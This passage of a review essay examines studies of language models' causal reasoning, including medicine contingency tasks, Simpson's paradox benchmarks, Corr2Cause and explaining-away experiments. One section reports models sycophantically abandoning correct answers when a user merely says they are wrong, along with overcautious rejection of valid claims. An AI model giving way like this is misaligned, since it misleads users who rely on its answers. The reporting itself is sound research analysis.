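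A third task in the December 2024 study had a similar scoring problem. The models read a superstition, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and two testimonies from believers. In one, the bad luck came before the supposed cause, and in the other it had a more plausible explanation. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. The average ratings were 57 for GPT-4o-Mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. But people who have never broken a mirror also have bad luck, so a rating above zero can be correct even if the superstition is false.

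### Do the models merely repeat causal language?

Carro and colleagues interpret the medical ratings as evidence that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it. Several other explanations fit the ratings at least as well.

A reluctance to answer exactly zero could explain some of the ratings above zero. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed people a light that made no difference to the chance of an electric shock. The average rating was 56.8 on a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes", and 39.3 on a scale that also allowed "definitely prevents", with "no effect" in the middle. With equal numbers of all four kinds of trial, the averages were 43.0 and 17.0. The illusion is therefore real in people, but one-sided scales exaggerate it. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and random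 answers on a one-sided scale average 50. The models were also given a one-sided scale, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme answers. This could explain a rating of 5 or 10, and perhaps the medians of 50, but not GPT-4o-Mini's 75.

Small samples also justify some ratings above zero. Even if 15 of 20 patients recover in both groups, the medicine may have a modest effect that chance has hidden. A common model assumes that the medicine and the background causes each produce recovery independently:

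P(recovery | treated) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

Here w₀ is the strength of the background causes and w₁ that of the medicine. Suppose every value of each from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone sees the data. After 15 recoveries out of 20 in each group, the average estimate of w₁ is about 0.29, so someone who reasoned perfectly from these assumptions could rate the medicine at 29. This rating is above zero because the model allows the medicine to help but not to harm, and it shrinks as the number of patients grows. Gemini's average of 33 is not far from it, but GPT-4o-Mini's 75 is much too high.

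The prompt also allowed only a number, so the models could not work out the answer in writing. To find ΔP from a list of up to 100 patients, a model must count four kinds of record and compare two fractions. It could fail by miscounting even if it used the right method. Carro and colleagues recommend testing step-by-step reasoning in future work.

The order of the patients may also have mattered. In the only scenario the 2025 paper prints in full, the first 13 patients took the medicine and recovered, and the last 13 took it and did not. The six patients listed between them were untreated, and three of them recovered. The recovery rate was therefore 50% with or without the medicine, although the paper's summary of the same scenario gives 80% for both. A model that gave extra weight to the start of the list would overrate the medicine, and transformers can have such a bias for reasons unrelated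 to causal reasoning. Shuffling the patients would test whether their order affected the results.

Because the list and its summary don't match, the models may also have been reporting the recovery rate among treated patients. That rate is 50% in the printed list and about 80% in the summary, and the models' medians were 50, 50 and 75. People make a similar mistake when they ignore untreated patients. Changing the recovery rate while keeping ΔP at zero would show whether the ratings change with it.

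Prior knowledge of particular medicines explains less. Paracetamol does reduce fever, so a model that knows this has good reason not to answer zero. But Carro and colleagues found no sign that models rated invented or unnamed medicines lower, and found a slight tendency to rate them higher. The models therefore cannot have been reciting facts about Glimber. A general expectation that medicines work could still raise every rating, and the prompt encouraged that expectation by stating that the medicine could "potentially" resolve the crisis immediately.

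Because every scenario had a ΔP of zero, the study also cannot show whether the models would have rated effective medicines higher. An earlier experiment did vary the evidence. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 how many DNA fragments showed an effect with and without a certain protein, and asked how strongly the protein caused or prevented it. They compared its estimates with those of a Bayesian model, which combines prior expectations with the data. When the Bayesian model's prior made all strengths equally likely, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.85 for causes and 0.72 for preventive factors.

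GPT-4 was therefore using the numbers, not only repeating causal phrases. Zhu and Griffiths also estimated GPT-4's priors, which looked similar to people's, though they could compare the two only by eye. GPT-4 may have inherited these priors from text. However, it received totals instead of a long list of patients, and a good fit across many levels of contingency doesn't guarantee good answers when ΔP is zero.

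### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the medical task with newer reasoning models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. That is encouraging, but newer models may have seen the answers to these familiar tests in training.

The closest recent experiment, in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable result. It described two communities of animals, one with 18 good acts and 8 bad ones and the other with 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked the smaller community 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, people chose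 the smaller company 40% of the time, GPT-5 9% and GPT-5.2 43%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between the nine models tested and people from 31 to 20 percentage points for communities, and from 9 to 6 for companies.

These choices may not reflect an illusion, because the prompt required a choice between two equally good options, and even a slight preference for the better-documented one could decide nearly every answer. That preference is partly justified, since more evidence makes a good record more trustworthy. But Mai and colleagues also tried a version in which the larger community had a slightly worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad ones against 9 and 4, and GPT-5.2 still chose the larger community 69% of the time. When both communities had the same number of acts and their records differed more clearly, it usually chose the better one. So it could use proportions,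 but the number of good acts often outweighed them, much as the number of treated recoveries does for people.

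## Problems in which the correlation misleads

The medicine task contained no correlation, but other problems contain a real one that is misleading. Ice cream sales and drownings, for example, rise together because hot weather increases both.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten language models on problems of this kind. Their benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is called CausalPitfalls and has six categories:

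- **Confounding and misleading associations:** Simpson's paradox, and selection bias, in which studying only a selected group such as hospital patients creates a correlation.
- **Interventions:** telling experimental evidence from observational evidence, and estimating the size of an effect.
- **Counterfactuals:** predicting what would have happened otherwise, and deciding whether a cause was necessary or sufficient.
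- **Mediation:** tracing effects that pass through intermediate steps.
- **Causal discovery:** working out which of two variables influences the other, and recognising when the data fit several answers.
- **Generalisation:** judging whether an effect holds in other populations, periods or settings.

A program generated 75 datasets from known causal diagrams, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Each dataset has more than 500 records.

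### A drug that looks helpful and does harm

In one Simpson's paradox problem, each record gives a patient's age group, whether the patient took a drug, and whether the patient recovered. Age affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. These invented figures for 800 patients follow the same pattern:

| | Young | Old | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 240/300 (80%) | 30/100 (30%) | 270/400 (68%) |
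| No drug | 85/100 (85%) | 120/300 (40%) | 205/400 (51%) |

In the hardest version of the question, the model is asked only whether the drug causally affects recovery. In the easiest version, it is told that age is the confounder, instructed to adjust for it, and asked whether Simpson's paradox is present.

A model that compares 68% with 51% and recommends the drug gets no credit. The right answer compares recovery rates within each age group, and in both groups the rate is lower with the drug. Half the patients are young, so the age-adjusted recovery rates are 55% with the drug and 62.5% without it. The drug lowers the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14. For full credit, the model must identify age as a confounder, report the results within each group and explain that the overall comparison is misleading.

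Du and colleagues presented the problems in two ways. In the direct version, the prompt contained the raw records and the model had to answer without code. In the code-assisted version, the model saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote a Python program to analyse the full dataset, and then interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the scores are percentages of the available points:

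| | Simpson's paradox, direct | Simpson's paradox, with code | Whole benchmark, direct | Whole benchmark, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9 | 76.0 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 | 62.3 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.6 | 58.9 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.7 | 56.0 | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3 | 47.4 | 26.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0 | 34.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
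| Mixtral 8x22B | 24.0 | 33.3 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.0 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 9.1 | 14.4 | 7.7 |

On Simpson's paradox, letting models write code raised the scores of the top five by 17 to 37 points. To gain that much, a model had to write a program that split the patients by age, then base its answer on the subgroups rather than the total. GPT-4.1 could evidently often do both, so many of its failures without code probably came from the counting. Without code, a model had to tally more than 500 records by reading them, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, which would also be hard for a person without a calculator.

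Code did not help every model. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B often wrote programs that failed to run. Given one chance to fix the errors, both scored slightly higher on the whole benchmark than without code.

Models scored much higher with hints. With code, GPT-4.1 averaged 58 on the questions with the most guidance and 20 on those with none, while o4-mini averaged 57 and 33. The psychology students likewise accepted a confounder once someone showed it to them.

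However, the hints also show a model what its answer will be graded on. On some problems, full marks require a numerical estimate, a measure of uncertainty, a diagnostic check and a discussion of limitations. A model that got the question without hints and answered it correctly in two sentences would lose most of the points, so a score of 33 doesn't mean that two thirds of the conclusions were wrong. The grading is also imprecise. When three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 answers, their scores differed from GPT-4o's by 11 points out of 100 on average.

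All ten models are now old. *CausalDS* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that analyse data with code, reports pass rates of 96.1% for GPT-6 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5 in one of its rankings. These rates aren't comparable with the CausalPitfalls scores, but they make it unlikely that the best current models still do as badly as GPT-4.1 did.

### When the name of the drink decides

Du and colleagues also tested whether a label could override the data. They generated 200 records about a drink, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. The drink improved health in one dataset and harmed it in another. They called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and asked three models whether it was beneficial.

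GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases, so it was no more accurate than the other two. The first two models behaved much like people with belief bias. Some influence from the name is reasonable, since a drink called UltraSugar probably contains a lot of sugar, but 200 records should count for more. The results include only one verdict per case, so they don't show how consistently the names had this effect.

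The models made a different mistake with real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher overall success rate than women. When asked whether this revealed bias, every model attributed the gap to either gender or Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues found no support for either explanation, because the differences within disciplines were consistent with chance. The published study that supplied the data had concluded that gender contributes to funding success, so models that gave gender as the cause may have been repeating a claim from their training text. Those that suggested Simpson's paradox applied a well-known warning about confounding where it did not fit.

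### Working out causes from correlations alone

Real problems mix statistical reasoning with knowledge about subjects such as drugs, drinks and grants. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed that knowledge by naming the variables only with letters. Each item in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal claim about two of them. The model must decide whether the claim follows, assuming that no other variables are involved.

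Suppose that A, B and C all correlate with one another, but that A and C are independent given B, meaning that their correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Four diagrams connect A and C only through B:

| Diagram | A and C overall | A and C given B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Correlated | Independent |
| C → B → A | Correlated | Independent |
| A ← B → C | Correlated | Independent |
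| A → B ← C | Independent | Correlated |

The first three diagrams fit the facts. The facts rule out the fourth, in which B is a collider, an effect shared by two causes. A model that makes a confounding-blind inference accepts that A directly causes C because the two correlate, but this is false in all three remaining diagrams. It does not follow that A directly causes B either, because that is true only in the first. If A is ice cream sales, B is hot weather and C is drownings, everyone knows that the third diagram is right, but we cannot tell that from the correlations alone.

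Jin and colleagues generated more than 200,000 items in this way and tested 17 models, which scored close to chance. Fine-tuning seemed to solve the problem until the researchers changed the wording of the test items. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports the resulting drop in F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Paraphrasing the items lowered the F1 score of RoBERTa, a small language model, from 95 to 55, and renaming the variables lowered GPT-3's from 86 to 47.

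People who had learned to solve these problems with variables named A, B and C could still solve them if the variables were renamed. The fine-tuned models must have relied on regularities in the wording. They did not get that shortcut from human mistakes, because a program had written the training items and labelled them correctly. So a model can learn a correlational shortcut from text that contains no bad reasoning. The result is weaker evidence about why the models did badly before fine-tuning. Untrained people would probably find these items very hard too.

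Reasoning models have since done much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that described the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method for such problems. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes each link that an independence rules out, here the one between A and C. It then identifies the colliders, works out any other directions that follow, and checks the claim against every diagram that remains. In a second version, they gave each of these four steps its own prompt.

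The last column of this table follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that they report:

| | F1 score | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 65 | 82% | 13% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66 | 63% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 80 | 88% | 6% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 84 | 78% | 1% |

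GPT-4 was scored on the original benchmark, which didn't include the description of the algorithm, so part of the improvement comes from the prompt. GPT-4 accepted almost a third of the invalid claims, which is consistent with a habit of reading correlation as causation, but a random guesser also accepted almost a third. The newer models rarely accepted invalid claims, and most of o3-mini's errors came from rejecting valid ones.

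Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that fine-tuning is bound to fail on large diagrams for mathematical reasons. Descriptions of two diagrams with many variables can be almost identical even though they require different answers. Under a theory of training that assumes fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, they prove that the model's scores for the right and wrong answers can differ by at most

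Bκ√(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the model's learned weights, κ limits the size of its internal representations, and δ measures how different the two cases look to the model. As δ shrinks, so does the model's ability to tell them apart. If this applies to real models, it is a source of error unrelated to human writing.

The evidence that it applies is weak. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate the problem with A → B → C and A ← B → C, which they say require opposite answers. In Corr2Cause, these two diagrams always get the same answer, because a claim counts as valid only if it holds in every diagram that fits the given correlations. Roy and Parbhoo's new test set, with 7 to 24 variables, contains only invalid claims, so a program that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

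### Paired questions with opposite answers

Renaming variables reveals a shortcut after a model has learned it. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, designed training data that would make one kind of shortcut backfire. They wrote pairs of similar questions about the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
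- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that answers a test question by recalling the most similar training question will therefore get it wrong.

The form of the question doesn't help either, because half the pairs use events for which the answers swap. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during the city's budget week, but budget week doesn't increase practice or speed. Other sets of questions cover chains, in which one event leads to a second and the second to a third, and colliders, in which two events both lead to a third.

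Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, first without fine-tuning and then after three kinds of it. One used only the answers. Another also included written reasoning steps, which stated the causal structure before the answer. The third began with the full steps and gradually stopped training the model to reproduce them, starting with the earliest words. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 questions:

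| | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Full reasoning steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Steps gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of answer-only training to the model matching questions by their wording. But a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would be wrong nearly every time, and the model trained only on answers was right 52% to 66% of the time. It seems to have learned very little from the answers, and not even the shortcut the test was designed to detect.

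Training on reasoning steps clearly helped, but the model may have remembered facts about particular events rather than learned to work out causes. Every test question has a partner in the training set about the same events, and the partner's reasoning steps describe how those events are related. A model could remember from the partner that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams and use this to answer the test question, but that wouldn't help with new events. A test on events that are not in the training set would show how much the model had learned about causal structure in general.

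Wang and colleagues also tested the models with irrelevant text added before the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on full steps and 9 for the model trained with steps gradually removed. They conclude that the second model relies less on wording. However, the test favours that model, because its training dropped the earliest words first and the irrelevant text was added at the start.

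### Too many causes or too few

A model that ignores confounding can be expected to claim causes that do not exist. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) report such an "optimism bias". They asked six models which of eight medical variables, including smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath, directly cause which others. Most models found a large share of the true links but also claimed many false ones, though GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect.

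The bias may be smaller than it looks. The eight variables form 56 ordered pairs, and only 8 of them are true links. A model that was right about 90% of the links and 90% of the other pairs would find about 7 true links and claim about 5 false ones, even with no bias towards either answer. Some of the false links are only technically wrong. For example, several models' answers included a direct link from smoking to shortness of breath. Smoking does cause shortness of breath in the ordinary sense, but in the correct diagram the effect passes through disease. The network is a well-known textbook example, so the solution may have been in GPT-5.2's training data.

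Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, review evidence that older GPT models often inferred causal relations between events in a text where there were none. They suggest this is because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. As with the order of events, a model could learn from accurate text to expect causes. They also describe the opposite error in Qwen models, which often failed to infer a cause when the text gave enough evidence for one. They think instruction tuning may have made these models too cautious. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

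Some models are far too reluctant to accept valid causal claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave five models short written cases in which the evidence either did or did not justify a causal claim:

| | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
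| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

None of these models tended to mistake correlation for causation here. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims, much like the students who thought a correlation ruled out a causal relationship. It might have learned this from text that repeats the warning that correlation is not causation, or from later training that rewarded caution. Chang suspects the later training but acknowledges that the models' answers alone are not enough to determine the cause.

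Chang also tested whether users could talk models out of correct answers. When a user argued for a flawed causal claim, most models kept their correct answers, although the paper's summary gives the opposite impression. Telling a model only that it was probably wrong and should think again had much more effect. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13% of its correct answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%.

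A model that gives way like this can endorse a confounded claim it had just correctly rejected, so its final answer provides little evidence of how it reasons about causes. Models may be especially likely to give way on causal questions. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that older models abandoned 30.1% of their correct answers to causal questions under criticism, compared with 2.1% in mathematics.

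The newer GPT-5.2 answered 92% of counterfactual questions by saying that the matter depended on missing information. Chang calls this paralysis, but the paper's error breakdown lists only 15% of the model's answers as excessive hedging. Judging what a short story leaves open is partly subjective, so the answer key may be responsible for some of its disagreement with the model.

### Finding the evidence by experiment

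In all these tests, the researchers chose both the question and the evidence. In *ACED* (2026), Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested models as agents, which choose their own actions over many steps. In part of the benchmark, the researchers still specify the comparison, and the agent only has to request data or experiments and interpret the results. Strong current models do this very well. On the simpler questions, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with at least one version of the agent software. On harder ones, such as listing every cause of an outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%.

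The other part is much harder. The agent receives a report that a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has lost output. About 25 controls might fix it. The agent may run 15 experiments, each of which either records 400 units as they are or changes some controls on a new batch of 400. It must then recommend a repair and explain the cause. The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing facts about greenhouses won't help.

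An answer counted as a full success if its repair recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and its explanation was mostly right. GPT-6 Astra achieved this in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models were below 4%, although Gemini had been among the best when the question named the comparison.

This table gives the share of cases in which the repair worked, whether or not the explanation was right. The GPT-6 figures are based on only 18 attempts per row, so small differences mean little.

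| What makes the correlation misleading | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes something look like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| A confounder reverses the apparent direction of the effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Selection has filtered the records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| One control improves only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
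| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

A single confounder makes a problem harder for these models, but they often overcome it by experiment. In the last two rows of the table, the loss has two causes that each need their own repair, and the models nearly always fail. The GPT-6 models have less trouble combining controls. When two controls worked mainly together, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 61% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 50%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3%. Both GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90% of cases, but tried a working repair in only about half. Their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose.

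Claude Opus 5.5 had trouble earlier in the process, testing a relevant control on its own in 59% of cases and every such control in the helpful direction in only 44%. Chen and colleagues point out that confounding and selection can make a correlation point the wrong way. An agent that followed the correlation would turn a control the wrong way, as a person who trusted the same records might. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often people would do this.

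Some of the failures come from poor record-keeping. At each turn, the agent saw only the latest result and its own notes, though it could run code on the stored data. Showing GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its rate of full success from 41% in its first run to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them in experiments. It found a working repair in about 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, though the program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. It rarely explained the cause correctly, and it also failed when there were two independent causes. Still, its success shows that correlations are useful for choosing which causes to test, as long as experiments are used to determine which are real.

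## Two causes of one effect: where models do not err as people do

If models inherit human habits of reasoning, they should make the same mistakes as people on the same questions. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* by giving more than 20 language models the 11 questions that 48 New York University students had answered for a 2017 study by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. The students had made two well-known errors, but most of the models made neither.

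### Burglars, earthquakes and sprinklers

The questions are about a collider, an effect that two causes share (C1 → E ← C2). *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, uses the textbook example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. When the alarm sounds, a burglary becomes more likely. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, a burglary becomes less likely again, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away. People do it, but usually too little, so they go on suspecting a burglary almost as much as before.

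The other error occurs when nobody knows whether the effect happened. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass, and the sprinkler runs on a fixed timer. Learning that it rained gives no information about whether the sprinkler ran. Yet in problems like this, people tend to rate one cause as more likely when the other is present. This is called a Markov violation, after the rule that determines which variables in a causal diagram should be independent. It is a correlational shortcut because people treat the causes as correlated with each other on the grounds that each is correlated with the effect. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) described both errors as apparent departures from optimal reasoning.

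Dettki and colleagues measure them as follows, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

EA = P(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 0) − P(C1 = 1 | E = 1, C2 = 1)

MV = |P(C1 = 1 | C2 = 1) − P(C1 = 1 | C2 = 0)|

EA is the drop in belief in one cause when the other turns out to be present instead of absent. It should be positive. MV is the size of the Markov violation and should be zero.

### How far belief should drop

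To work out what a consistent reasoner would answer, we need a rule for how the causes combine. Dettki and colleagues use the "leaky noisy-OR" rule, which extends the earlier formula for a medicine and its background causes to two named causes:

P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C1 (1 − m₂)^C2

Here b is the background, the chance that the effect occurs when neither named cause is present, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so it drops out.

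Suppose that the background is 0.1, each cause has a strength of 0.8, and each is present half the time. The chance of the effect is then 0.10 with neither cause, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 with both. Because the two states of C1 are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule only has to compare these figures. When the effect has occurred:

- If C2 is absent, P(C1) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89
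- If C2 is present, P(C1) = 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

Belief in C1 drops by 0.35. The same assumptions answer all 11 questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is the effect? | 0.10 with neither cause, 0.82 with one, 0.96 with both |
| How likely is C1, if nothing is known about the effect? | 0.50 if C2 is present, 0.50 if it is absent |
| How likely is C1, if the effect occurred? | 0.54 if C2 is present, 0.66 if unknown, 0.89 if absent |
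| How likely is C1, if the effect did not occur? | 0.17 in all three cases |

The students' drop was only about 0.1. But 0.35 is not the correct answer either, because Rehder and Waldmann never told the students how strong or how common the causes were. Someone who assumed a higher background should explain away less. The task has no numerically correct answer, so a model with a larger drop than the students' is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers can still check whether answers move in the right direction and are consistent with each other.

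### What the models did

The questions came with short stories about weather, economics or sociology, subjects that Rehder and Waldmann expected students to know little about. Some students read that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Others read that urbanization causes low mobility, so general knowledge could not consistently favour one answer. The students first studied the material and took a test on it, and a diagram stayed on screen while they answered. The models received everything in one prompt and replied with a number from 0 to 100.

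The thesis lists 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or 29 versions counting the reasoning settings of the GPT-5 models separately. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short paper on the same experiment, reports that 24 versions explained away more than the students did and three did not explain away at all. No more than eight had a Markov violation above 0.05 when they answered directly.

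The thesis also ranks the versions on both measures. This table compares them with the students, again for direct answers to the original stories:

| | Explained away less than students | Explained away more than students |
|---|---|---|
| Linked the causes more than students did | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Linked them less, or not at all | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano at minimal effort | The other 23 |

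Only three models made both errors at least as badly as the students, and all three are small or old. GPT-4.1 mini was among the best at explaining away but still treated the causes as linked, so a model can make one error without the other. GPT-5 nano explained away less than the students at minimal reasoning effort but more than they did at every higher setting. Its training data was the same at each setting, so a human-like score can depend on how much a model reasons before answering.

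The newest models in the study date from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for current models, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that their errors are more like people's.

The models that avoided the students' errors still agreed closely with the students overall, with a rank correlation that reached about 0.85. The correlation covers all 11 questions and depends mostly on the large differences between them. For example, nearly everyone rates the effect as far more likely with both causes than with neither. The two errors involve much smaller differences between a few of the questions, so a model can avoid them and still correlate highly with the students. Someone who saw only the correlation could easily conclude that these models reason just as people do.

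### Nonsense names and irrelevant text

Dettki and colleagues also varied the prompts by replacing the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", adding irrelevant text, and asking for step-by-step reasoning before the numerical answer. They used every combination of these three changes, including none of them, which gave eight versions of the task.

According to the thesis, using nonsense names alone had little systematic effect. The models therefore did not need facts about cities or religion to answer well, which rules out the simplest kind of recitation.

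Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did more harm. The text was either placeholder Latin or a stray sentence from another story, such as a definition of interest rates. It made Markov violations more common, though still less pronounced than the students', and made the models' answers less consistent with one another. To measure consistency, the researchers fitted the noisy-OR rule to a model's answers to ten questions and used it to predict its answer to the eleventh. They repeated this for each question and calculated R², which is 1 when every prediction is perfect.

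On the original stories, the students scored 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored up to 0.99, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.28 when it answered directly. When told to reason step by step, no model scored below 0.69. This instruction also raised Flash-Lite's correlation with the students from 0.34 to 0.85 and undid much of the damage from irrelevant text.

Dettki and colleagues found that irrelevant text hurt most when the names were nonsense too. But the prompts with nonsense names also gained more text, about 300 tokens compared with about 43 for the ordinary ones, going by the average prompt lengths in the thesis. The larger effect may therefore come from the amount of distracting text rather than its combination with unfamiliar names.

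There are no human answers to either kind of altered prompt. A student who had to reason about "u8jzPde0Ig" through several lines of Latin might do much worse than these models.

### Two accounts of the same four models

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), reached different conclusions in its two versions. It asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro the questions. In the first version, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro failed to explain away and linked the two causes even more strongly than the students did. The paper concluded that the association that influences people often influences models too, and that models rely more than people on knowledge of the subject.

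The later version, which Dettki, Lake and colleagues published in the proceedings of a cognitive science conference, drops both conclusions. In it, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini rated C1 at about 50 whether or not C2 was present, and only GPT-3.5 linked the causes. Gemini's correlation with the students rose from 0.37 to 0.76, the highest of the four.

The prompts in the two versions differ. The later one defines each variable and contrasts "high" urbanization with "normal", while the earlier one defines none and contrasts "high" with "low". The later version also specifies Gemini Pro 1.5, so the model may have changed too. The later version, published at a conference, supersedes the first and is the better guide. Still, a change this large suggests that a single model's score on such a test depends a good deal on the prompt.

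The conference version also splits explaining away into two parts. In the worked example, belief in C1 starts at 0.66 when only the effect is known. It should fall to 0.54 if C2 is present and rise to 0.89 if C2 is absent. None of the four models clearly did both. Gemini lowered its estimate when C2 was present but barely raised it when C2 was absent. GPT-4o adjusted mainly in the other case, raising its estimate when C2 was absent. Claude also raised its estimate when C2 was absent, but wrongly raised it when C2 was present too.

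The measure in the 2026 study adds the two parts (0.12 + 0.23 = 0.35), so a model can score well by doing only one of them. GPT-4o had the second-highest score for explaining away in the thesis, but much of that score may come from raising its estimate when C2 was absent. The alarm example, in which an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, illustrates the other part, lowering the estimate when C2 is present.

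The students' explaining away may have looked weaker than it was because they answered with a slider that started at 50, which could have kept their answers near the middle of the scale. In the conference version, their average answers spanned 66 points and GPT-4o's spanned 95. Shrinking a drop of 0.35 in that proportion would still leave 0.24, more than twice the drop the students showed. The slider also cannot have produced their Markov violations, because pulling two answers towards 50 makes them more alike.

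### Causes that nobody mentioned

Most models also gave less weight than people to causes outside the story. Dettki and colleagues measure this by subtracting the fitted strength of background causes from the average fitted strength of the two named causes. A result near 1 means that a named cause nearly always produces the effect and that almost nothing else does. The students scored about 0.45, most models scored higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash came close to 1.

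This difference accounts for some of the gap in explaining away. A background of 0.3 and strengths of 0.75, for example, would give the students' score of 0.45. If each cause is present half the time, a consistent reasoner with those assumptions should lower belief in C1 by only 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a reasoner who assumes no background and causes that never fail. So the students' weak explaining away was partly reasonable, given what they seem to have assumed. It was probably still too weak, because at the same base rates the drop should be at least 0.14 whenever strength exceeds background by 0.45.

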